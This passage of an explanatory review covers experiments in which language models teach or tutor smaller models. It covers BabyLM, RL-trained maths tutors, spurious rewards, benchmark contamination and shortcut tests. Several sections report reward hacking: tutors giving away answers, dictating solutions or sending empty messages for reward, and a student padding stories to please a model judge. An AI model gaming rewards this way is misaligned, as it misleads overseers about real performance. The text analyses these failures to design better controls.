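Architecture and training objective made a much larger difference. GPT-BERT is about the same size as the GPT-2 student and learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It had no teacher and scored 7.3 points higher than plain GPT-2. A teacher might help GPT-BERT too, but we can't tell from the leaderboard.

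Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interactive teaching is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora", although they expect researchers to keep working on it.

### One million words against 410 million

Mayer Martins and colleagues make a much stronger claim about storytelling itself. They report that 1 million words of interaction improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of ordinary training.

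Every story began with the same opening, which ended "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". Llama gave up to three points each for readability, narrative coherence and creativity. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, the reward was

(points / 9 + 0.4 × length / 100) / 1.4.

A story of length 82 with six points earned 0.71. Eighty extra words count for almost as much as three points, however bad the story is. A student pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but its marks stayed close to zero.

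The figure of 410 million comes from comparing two students. One was pretrained on 90 million words and averaged 2.3 points out of 9 after the storytelling lessons, more than a student pretrained on 500 million words without lessons. But Llama scored both by the same criteria it used for the reward, and on the opening that the taught student had practised 331,200 times. The result shows that reinforcement learning is an efficient way to raise this judge's scores on this task. The researchers would need human readers or a different judge, and new openings, to show that the stories improved. They acknowledge that the rewards are only a rough guide to quality and that human ratings would strengthen the work.

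The printed samples aren't reassuring. Llama gave four points to a story, drawn at random from the last third of the 90-million-word student's training, that includes "Her newence was based upon her key to the audit".

The 1 million words come to three per story, so the figure apparently includes Llama's three marks but not the opening, which alone has 16 words. The student wrote about 20 million words of its own. Interaction saved text but not computation, since the lessons took 20 hours on one graphics card, whereas ordinary training on 410 million words would have taken less than five.

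One sign of a wider benefit is that the fully pretrained student's accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent on a test of tracking which objects are in which boxes. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that coherent stories require the same skill. But this test gives erratic results for small models. In another study, a student that was barely above chance on BLiMP scored 40.9 per cent on it, so a rise of 2.8 points in one training run is weak evidence.

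### Holding a conversation

*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach small models to give relevant replies. Before this training, when the student was asked what it liked to do in summer, its answer began "What's the matter?" In the paper's method, ContingentChat, the student writes the next turn in a real telephone conversation and Llama writes a better one. Preference optimisation then moves the student towards Llama's version, over five rounds.

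The best student scored 75.7 on BLiMP, compared with 70.5 for the base model, and a combined measure of cohesion rose from 0.425 to 0.496. But the students also differed in how much text they could process at once, and this affected them more than the teaching did. With the same teaching method, students that could process 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens scored 75.7, 71.4 and 55.6 on BLiMP. The gain over the base model may therefore have little to do with Llama.

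Salhan and colleagues also tried a teacher that adapted its language to a learner's level, moving from elementary to advanced English. Reversing the order gave almost the same BLiMP score, 75.3 compared with 75.2. Human judges found the best students' conversations grammatical and cohesive, but rejected them on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, pretrained a student on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They then tried six kinds of further training. Two used preference optimisation on fixed pairs of a suitable reply and a random one. The other four used reinforcement learning to reward the student's own replies. In the test, the student had to prefer a child's real reply to a random one of the same length:

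| Further training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Pairs with real children's replies | 68.4% |
| Pairs with replies written by Llama | 64.9% |
| Reward for sharing words with Llama's reply | 62.0% |
| Reward for similar meaning to Llama's reply | 61.1% |
| Reward from a model's quality score | 60.6% |
| Reward for replies that Llama finds probable | 63.7% |

All four rewards made the student worse at this test. The only clear improvement came from real children's replies, in training that didn't respond to the student's writing. The test used new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, so even this gain is narrow. BLiMP scores stayed between 55 and 57 per cent throughout. Padovani and colleagues didn't search extensively for good training settings, and some of the reinforcement learning was unstable, so better-tuned rewards might do less harm.

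### Which caregiver responses help grammar

Parents seldom correct a child's grammar outright. They are more likely to say "what?", carry on with the topic, or reuse the child's sentence pattern, for example by answering "I eat" with "Mommy eats too". *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, September 2026) compared several such responses, which is hard to do with children because each child gets all of them.

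They pretrained small GPT-2-style students on caregivers' speech. For each type of response, they also trained a reward model on recorded conversations to predict from a child's sentence how the caregiver would react. The student then wrote sentences and received the predicted reaction as its reward. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds each for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the final writing. A classifier designed for children's conversation judged whether the students' sentences were grammatical. The table gives the estimated change in the percentage of grammatical sentences, after allowing for length and invented words:

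| Response behind the reward | 1 million words of pretraining | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver doesn't need to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges the sentence | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The changes for acknowledgement were not statistically significant. Reuse of a pattern works as a signal because competent speakers are more likely to repeat a correct pattern. Closeness in meaning may have backfired because caregivers often repair a faulty sentence while keeping its meaning, so that "he a lion" might get the reply "yes, he's a lion". The reward model would then reward the faulty sentence.

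None of these rewards reliably improved results on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test with a child's vocabulary. This may be because reinforcement learning acts only on sentences the student writes, while the tests contain many it would never write. The students may also have moved towards safe patterns they already knew, such as "he is a turtle", without learning new grammar. Liu and colleagues leave this open and propose tests built around the mistakes that children and models actually make.

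They did raise both test scores with an idealised reward for grammatical sentences. But they had trained that reward model on sentences from the two tests, so the result shows only that reinforcement learning can change the scores when the reward directly targets them.

### After the separate track

The interaction track lasted one year. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, merged it into the text-only tracks because few teams had entered and none of their models had outperformed those in the main text-only track. Whether the second reason holds depends on which models are compared. The storytelling model averaged 37.6, more than the two prize winners in the main text-only track (36.6 and 35.5) but less than another model trained only on text (39.0).

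The 2026 rules still allow teams to use a teacher and keep the correction baseline. They now also set a budget for scores, of 100 million in the larger track and 10 million in the smaller. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the smaller track's leaderboard had 127 entries by September 2026. The paper's two models, which used a modified architecture and no teacher, averaged 37.9 and 38.2 and ranked 60th and 53rd. Plain GPT-2 averaged 37.4.

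With gaps this small, a higher place on the leaderboard can't show that a teacher helped. A team could test whether a teacher helps by pretraining several copies of GPT-BERT with different seeds, then giving half of them lessons from a teacher and the other half the same amount of ordinary text.

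## When the student's score rises for the wrong reason

The winner of the BabyLM interaction track gained most of its lead before its teacher had read any stories. Much larger gains can be just as misleading. A student's score can rise because the teacher gave the student the answers, because almost any training would have raised the score, or because the teacher has adapted to one exam or one student. The higher score is real in each case, so detecting these causes requires a different comparison rather than a more careful repeat of the same exam.

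### A tutor that gives the answer away

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to tutor a simulated student in maths. The tutor's reward depends on how much the student improves. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeps the same weights throughout, so it learns only in the sense that it may solve more problems with a tutoring conversation in its prompt than without one.

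TutorRL, an earlier method (Dinucu-Jianu et al., 2025), tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's words still in the prompt. A tutor that asks good questions might raise the student's chance of success from 25 to 60 per cent, but one that states the answer would raise it to nearly 100. TutorRL therefore penalises tutors when a judge model detects that they have given the answer away. This penalty conflicts with the reward for the student's success, so the developer has to balance the two.

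Macina and colleagues changed the exam instead, giving the student a new version of the problem it had discussed. For example, after discussing the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the student has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new versions, and the researchers kept one only if the same model reached the intended answer again without seeing it. The exam also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's own messages.

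The researchers added two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not give the student the solution. A judge model votes three times on each condition, and a conversation that fails either one receives −0.2, however well the student does. A tutor also fails the second condition if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?"

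If the conversation passes, the reward starts from the student's gain:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the student improved, or after − before if it did not.

"Before" and "after" are the shares of 16 attempts that the student gets right. If the student goes from 4 correct attempts to 10, the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. If the student goes from 12 to 14, the gain is (0.875 − 0.75) / 0.25, which is also 0.5, because in both cases the student now fails half as often. A fall from 4 to 2 gives a gain of −0.125. The program reduces a positive gain if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

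### Why a better exam didn't stop it

To find out what each part of the design does, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters and then trained it again with one part missing. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's next message to a human teacher's in recorded conversations:

| Training | Gain on a new version | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
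|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Exam on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave the solution away in 61 per cent of conversations, and the student gained about as much as before. The new exam did not reward giving the solution away, but it did not penalize it either. In the paper's words, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". A developer who looked only at the student's gain would have seen no difference between the two tutors.

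Hiding the tutor's words did not always keep them out of the student's notes, because some tutors during development told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The correctness condition therefore also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

The 13 per cent in the third row is unreliable. That tutor often used up its message limit on private reasoning, so 27 per cent of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't hand over the solution. The comparison also uses only one size of tutor, with one random seed and one checkpoint for each version. It shows which behaviours changed when a part of the method was missing, but other runs might give different sizes of effect. With the full method, this small tutor still had a handover rate of 31 per cent. A 27-billion-parameter tutor handed over the solution in 9 per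 cent of conversations both before and after training.

*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the original problem in the exam and let the student see the conversation. It measured the student's accuracy without the conversation, and relied on a filter to stop the tutor from giving the answer away. The filter works out every number and arithmetic expression in a message and blocks the message if any equals the correct answer. If the answer is 7, the filter blocks "21 ÷ 3" but allows "3x = 21".

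A tutor can therefore do every step except the last. The student solved 69.0 per cent of the problems after sessions with the trained tutor, 48.6 per cent with the untrained one and 36 per cent unaided. These figures don't measure how much of the method the student could use on another problem, where the gain may be much smaller. With Macina and colleagues' largest tutor, the student's gain was 0.46 on the problem it had discussed and 0.29 on a new version.

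Xu and colleagues also tried penalising the tutor for blocked messages. A small penalty left the student's accuracy unchanged, while a larger one lowered it to 57.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with the finding that a tutor must be penalised for handing over the solution, but the two designs differ. In Sherpa, a blocked message never reaches the student, so the tutor loses a turn even without a penalty. The penalty also applied to messages that gave nothing away but didn't suit the student's preferred way of learning. Cetin and colleagues' penalty for surprising steps also lowered the reward for copying.

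### Gains without a lesson

Some of a student's improvement may have nothing to do with the tutor. Macina and colleagues tested two tutors that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of conversations. When these tutors' words were hidden, the student still gained 0.13 and 0.14 on new versions, and they conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. During development, some tutors exploited this by sending messages with no content and still receiving the reward for the student's progress.

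The gain formula also inflates the result a little. Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, both before and after a conversation that teaches it nothing, and the first measurement is exactly right. The formula divides any lucky rise in the final 16 attempts by 0.5, which doubles it, but leaves an unlucky fall unchanged. The average gain is therefore about 0.05 instead of zero.

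A tutor that writes only "go on", for as many turns as the real tutor, controls for both effects. The real tutor accounts for any gain in the student's score beyond the gain with this control.

Reinforcement learning can also raise a score without teaching the student anything about the subject. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. It scored 49.4 per cent before training:

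| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The strangest of these cases is rewarding answers by coin flip. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which four answers to a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. When a coin flip sets each reward, a wrong answer is as likely to be reinforced as a right one.

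Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although nothing ran the code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training on coin flips, the share with code reached 95.6 per cent. The researchers got much of the benefit without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

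They trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard that stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 10 per cent can rise only to 12 per cent before the push stops. A token at 85 per cent would have to reach 102 per cent, so it never hits the upper limit. Random pushes could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

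The same false rewards usually had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that large gains on Qwen models can occur without real improvement in capability.

### An exam the student has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had met the exam during pretraining, a problem known as contamination. They showed two models the first 60 per cent of each question and let them continue. The second set of questions, LiveMathBench, is newer:

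| Model | Questions | Completed the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH 500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH 500 problems, because it completed the questions from their beginnings too often to have been guessing. Wu and colleagues also found that the model's starting score was too low because the standard chat format made it perform worse. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the level it could already reach without that format.

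They then trained Qwen on long arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated, so it couldn't have seen them. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it. Ten-step arithmetic differs from competition maths in kind and difficulty as well as novelty, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Newly written competition problems of matched difficulty would be a stronger test. The closest test in the original study is AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. On it, all rewards other than the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

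Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the model often improved more without it. Coin-flip rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH 500 within 100 steps, though without clipping its training later became unstable and its score dropped sharply. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may have seen the same exam questions, did not improve similarly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how strong the model already is.

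Their evidence against contamination is weaker than it looks, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH 500. Their mathematical account also explains less than they suggest. It can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less under random rewards, but not why the score rises. The account measures how much of the push towards right answers is lost when coin flips replace correct rewards. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, correct rewards give those attempts a total push of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. The expected loss of push under coin flips is 12 × 4/16, which is also 3. The two quantities are equal for any number of right attempts, so on average no push remains.

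Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the answers to MATH 500 fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. This didn't happen with LiveMathBench, or with Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated questions by adjusting particular neurons.

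Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath, another set of questions, as contaminated, because Qwen's score on it jumped. But when Wu and colleagues gave the same model the first 60 per cent of each MinervaMath question, it could complete only 0.37 per cent of the questions. Either a model can remember an answer without remembering how the question was worded, or something besides memory raised the score.

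*Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review of this work, considers the cause still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It does find agreement on the practical lesson that almost any reward can look useful on an exam older than the model.

This affects experiments with teachers too. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on maths solutions, and Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2 per cent of the MATH 500 questions. Comparing two teachers with copies of the same student is safer than relying on the total gain, because both copies start with the same memorised material. But one teacher's style may still be better at bringing out a memorised answer.

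### A teacher that learns the exam

A teacher can adapt to an exam without reading it, because every score it receives contains a little information about the correct answers. For example, a teacher that knows nothing about the subject could give a different random list of answers to each of 101 students taking an exam with 100 yes-or-no questions. The students write down the answers they are given, and the teacher learns only their total scores. It then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50 and takes the majority answer to each question across all the lists. On average, this combined list gets about 79 questions right. With 401 students, it gets more than 90. On a new exam with different questions, the same list would get only about 50 right on average.

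Real teachers can't do this so directly, because they choose or write texts that the students then have to learn from. But they still get the same information. The teacher in the ten-sentence experiment received thousands of scores from one exam, and Engstrom and colleagues' meta-gradient selection showed signs of overfitting.

If the teacher's students outscore randomly taught ones only on the exam that supplies the feedback, that suggests their lead comes from adaptation to that exam. Comparing the two groups on both the old exam and a fresh one is better than comparing only the teacher's students' scores across exams, because the fresh exam may be harder. If the teacher's students lead by 12 points on the old exam and by 3 on the fresh one, about 9 points of the lead come from adaptation. Sundaram and colleagues guarded against such adaptation by splitting their hard problems into two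 halves.

An exam stays fresh only if nobody uses it to make decisions. If a developer tries 50 teachers and keeps the one that does best on the reserve exam, that exam has become part of the training. Having three sets of questions therefore helps: one for feedback, one for choosing between teachers, and one that nobody uses until the end.

If every exam of the same kind shares a weakness, new questions of that kind can't reveal it. Macina and colleagues' largest tutor stopped asking the student to work independently, apparently because the exam follows a single problem and the benefits of independent practice appear over several. Testing the student on another set of single problems would not show this loss, but an exam at the end of a series of lessons might. Similarly, new questions of the same kind may not expose a shortcut the student has learned.

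### A teacher that suits only one student

If the same student supplies every reward, the teacher may learn that student's quirks. For example, it might learn that a certain phrase makes this student check its arithmetic. The phrase then raises the score but isn't good teaching for other students.

Xu and colleagues trained one tutor with a single kind of student and another with four kinds. All the students were copies of Qwen3 1.7B, but three of the four kinds accepted only messages that suited a particular preference, such as comparing two approaches or explaining the current subgoal. The researchers then replaced Qwen with other models. These are the shares of problems solved by students without a preference:

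| Tutor | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method | 63.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Sherpa, one kind of student | 63.1% | 13.0% | 39.4% |
| Sherpa, four kinds of student | 76.2% | 25.1% | 62.1% |

The tutor trained with one kind of student beat the untrained tutor by almost ten points with Qwen, but did worse than the untrained tutor with both new models. The tutor trained with four kinds of student kept a clear lead with all three models, even though all four kinds used the same underlying model. Varied demands were apparently enough to stop the tutor from relying on a few tricks, though this comparison tests only one trained copy of each tutor with the new students.

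A tutor can also adapt to the model that judges it, just as the storytelling student may have adapted to Llama. Macina and colleagues changed both the student and the judge for one of their tests. Their largest tutor scored 0.96 for giving the right amount of support, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model it started from scored 0.60. Xu and colleagues asked 96 high school teachers to compare individual replies, and they preferred the trained tutor in 79.6 per cent of the judgements that weren't ties. That is good evidence that the replies don't just score well with a model judge, but they weren't tested with human students.

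### Which control to use

The table matches each suspicion to a control, which should use the same budget as the original experiment:

| Suspected cause | Control | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor gives the answer away | Test a new version of the problem with the tutor's words hidden | The gain shrinks |
| The student copies the solution into its own notes | Have a separate judge count handovers | Handovers are common, even if the gain holds up |
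| The student improves without the lesson | Use a tutor that says nothing useful, or random rewards | Most of the gain remains |
| The student saw the exam in pretraining | Show it only the start of each question, and test it on newer questions of similar difficulty | It completes many old questions, and gains less on new ones |
| The teacher has adapted to the exam | Give a fresh exam to its students and to randomly taught ones | Its students' lead shrinks |
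| The teacher has adapted to one student | Teach students from other model families | The advantage over an untrained teacher shrinks or disappears |
| The teacher has adapted to one judge | Use a different judge, preferably human | The new judge sees less improvement |

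## Testing which rule the student has learned

Even if a student's gain holds up under every check for leaked answers, familiar exam questions and adapted teachers, the student may have learned a shortcut, like the child who adds whenever a problem contains "altogether".

Training does not favor the intended rule over a simpler one that fits the same data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training data contain only two such strings, a list of those two can be a shorter rule than one that compares lengths. The list fits the training data but fails on every other string of this form.

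To test whether a student has learned the intended rule or a shortcut, we need conflict cases, inputs where the two rules give different answers. An ordinary exam may contain hardly any. If the rules disagree on three questions out of 100, a student that follows the shortcut still scores 97%. On yes-or-no questions that are all conflict cases, the same student scores close to 0%, one that follows the intended rule scores close to 100%, and one that guesses scores about 50%. A score far below chance is strong evidence that the student follows that particular shortcut, while a score near chance is little evidence of what it learned.

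### The word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test of this kind for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" guarantees "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the same check gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

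Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts:

| The model answers "yes" if the second sentence is | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Made only of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| An unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

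The models had trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong answer for only 261. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, and a model could get those right by using another shortcut about the word "not".

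McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best language models. All four did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS they almost always answered "yes", so they were nearly perfect when "yes" was right. When "yes" was wrong, they mostly scored below 10 per cent, while guessing would score 50. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs that only swapped subject and object.

The questions were harder than usual, but difficulty doesn't explain such one-sided errors. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample and did about equally well whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

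The researchers then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data and retrained the models. Most now did very well on HANS, but BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. A teacher rewarded for the student's accuracy on the ordinary test would therefore have received very little extra reward for adding those examples.

Adding counterexamples can also create a new shortcut. In one trial, the researchers left out passive sentences where the answer was "yes" but kept those where it was "no". BERT then got every passive sentence wrong where the answer was "yes", probably because it had learned that a passive sentence means "no". A teacher that tries to correct a shortcut therefore has to check that its corrections don't share some other feature the student could use as a shortcut.

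### How training data decides between two rules

The rule a student learns can depend on data that seem unrelated to the task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule is hierarchical, using the sentence's grammatical structure to find the main verb and moving its auxiliary, "does", to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

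All the training questions came from statements where the two rules agree. The students' second task was to copy statements unchanged, and the researchers varied only the statements used for this task. Some had a clause in the middle that separated the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn example. Others had extra clauses only at the end.

Every student scored 100 per cent on the ordinary test. None of the 50 students in each condition learned the hierarchical rule when they had no interrupted statements to copy, but most learned it when all the copied statements were interrupted. Predicting the next word in an interrupted statement requires tracking which verb belongs to which subject, and this seems to have carried over to forming questions.

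When the researchers mixed the two kinds of statement, students trained on the same data split into groups. Those that settled on a rule ended near 0 or near 100 per cent on the conflict cases. If half the students score 0 and half score 100, their average of 50 could be mistaken for guessing. Other students never settled on a rule, and their accuracy on conflict cases kept swinging during training while their ordinary test score stayed perfect. A tester therefore needs to check several students, each at several checkpoints. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 seeds per setting on the same task.

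The variety of the interrupted statements also mattered. With fewer than five different sentence structures, students memorised those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, students reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A teacher that has found a useful kind of sentence may therefore need to vary it, even if the exam score doesn't improve. These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, so the thresholds probably won't apply to larger ones.

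### What the alternation students learned

In the second task of the 2021 experiment, the exam consisted of sentences such as "a d a d", and the oracle chose only sentences of that form. Ter Hoeve and colleagues did not report what a student should score if it has learned the alternation, but we can calculate it ourselves under three assumptions:

- All ten letters are equally likely to come first.
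- The other nine are equally likely to come second.
- Sentences of two, four, six, eight and ten letters are equally common.

After the first two letters, the rest of the sentence is certain. The total loss is therefore ln 10 + ln 9 = 4.50, however long the sentence is. The average sentence has six letters, so the average loss per letter is 0.75 and the perplexity is 2.1. If the exam also counts a token that marks the end, the student must predict which of the five lengths the sentence has. This adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the total loss and one token to the length, and the perplexity becomes 2.4.

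The same method gives the scores for students that know less. In the last column, every student is assumed to know how common each length is:

| What the student knows | Letters only | With an end token |
|---|---|---|
| Which letters exist | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Also that no letter comes twice in a row | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| The alternation | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Students taught by the oracle averaged between 6.8 and 9.4, depending on the seed. The reported standard deviations are too small for any of the 25 students to have scored below 3. So a teacher can choose exactly the right kind of sentence and still produce a student that predicts the language less well than the rule allows. The oracle's lessons also shared many more neighbouring pairs of letters with the exam than random lessons did, which could be a simpler explanation for their large advantage.

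But these scores don't prove that the students failed to learn the alternation. Here are two hypothetical students reading "a d a d a d", with the probability each gives to the correct letter:

| Student | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternation | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 7.0 |
| Alternation | 0.32% | 0.32% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 7.0 |

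The second student has learned to alternate, but it is far too sure about how sentences begin. This could easily happen after a lesson of ten sentences, because typically only six or seven of the ten letters would begin a sentence. The loss at each position would show which student the real ones resemble more, and the experimenters could have computed it from the exam they already had.

Other evidence makes the second student less likely. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model called BabyBERTa needed a few hundred examples to learn a simple rule, and thousands to learn a word-order rule that infants can pick up from fewer than ten. That study used a different model and different rules, so its results are only a rough guide to what ten sentences could teach.

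### Five tests, from cheap to costly

Conflict cases are a good place to start because they need only the student's answers. In the alternation language, we could pick two letters that never appeared next to each other in the lesson, such as c and f, and show the student "c f c". Under the alternation rule, the next letter should be f. A student that has memorised letter pairs will instead predict a letter that followed c in the lesson. If the student passes many such cases, it has learned more than letter pairs, but it could still be using a different shortcut that nobody thought to test.

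Invented words or facts take more work to write, but they prevent the student from answering from memory. In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, Xu (2026) invented a battery whose usable charge depends on the current. A model with 2 billion parameters wrote training answers with either a sheet of rules in its prompt or the sheet and a worked solution. Xu kept the answers with a correct result and trained a copy of the model on each kind, without the sheet in the prompt. The practice questions all had one stage, such as a single period of discharge, while some of the test questions had two.

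In one of these, a battery with a nominal charge of 20 ampere-hours starts 70 per cent full. It supplies 9 amperes for 35 minutes and then 16 amperes for 15 minutes. Under the invented rule, the usable charge is 15 ampere-hours in the first stage and 13.3 in the second, which leaves the battery 5 per cent full. A student that uses the nominal 20 ampere-hours throughout gets 23.75 per cent. A student that calculates the usable charge for the first current and keeps it for the second gets 8.3 per cent. Since each mistake leads to a different answer, a wrong answer can show which mistake the student made.

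With numbers that had not appeared in training, both kinds of student solved 87.5 per cent of the one-stage questions. On two-stage questions, students trained on answers written from the sheet alone solved 58.3 per cent, while those trained on answers written with worked solutions solved 23.6 per cent. When Xu repeated the experiment with newly written training answers, the gap was 14.6 points. The worked solutions had led to shorter training answers, so Xu also gave those students ten passes through the data instead of six, to make the amount of text similar. This reduced the gap to 16.3 points with the first set of answers and 6.2 points with the second, and the 6.2-point gap could be due to chance. Part of these students' weakness on two-stage questions may therefore have come from too little training rather than from learning a different rule.

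A third test changes the surface of the language and keeps its structure. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to English verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs". A student that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "donkey", would write "plays". One group of GPT-2-sized students first trained on text with many sentences where the two rules give different verb forms, and another group trained on text without such sentences. Both groups then trained on English text where the rules give the same form. On a test of agreement, the first group scored 61.5 per cent and the second 56.0.

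The researchers then repeated the experiment with new token numbers for the second round of training. The language was still English, with the same grammar, but the students had to learn every word again. The first group's lead fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. When 1,000 tokens kept their old numbers, the lead was 5.8 points. What the students had learned about agreement evidently depended on familiar words. But the researchers had frozen most of the network during the second round, leaving the students little freedom to connect new words to an old rule. So although passing this kind of test is good evidence of an abstract rule, a student may fail it only because it hasn't learned the new vocabulary well enough.

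Position-by-position loss requires the student's probabilities, which the companies behind many commercial models don't provide in full. It shows where a student predicts well, but not why. A student could have a low loss on the third letter of "a d a d" because it learned the alternation or because it memorised a pair, so the measure works best on conflict cases.

The most demanding tests examine the student's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from these activations, such as which noun is the subject. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the student may not be using it. For example, earlier work found that BERT was good at verb agreement, which requires it to distinguish subjects from objects, but its score on swapped subjects and objects showed that it did not use the distinction when judging inference.

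An intervention goes further than probing because it tests whether changing the activations changes the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used both methods to study hierarchies of concepts rather than of grammar. In four models and five subject areas, linear probes could recover which concept was the parent of which, and changing the activations along the directions the probes found altered the models' next-token predictions. Such a result shows that those activations affect the output in the contexts tested, but not that the student relies on nothing else. A large change may also push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

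### Tracing a sentence to the teacher or the student

A student trained on a teacher's solutions may reason like the teacher on new problems, or it may revert to the way it reasoned before training. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies this by comparing the teacher, the student before training, and the student after training. The trained student solves new problems, and all three models then assign a probability to each sentence in its solutions, given the sentences before it.

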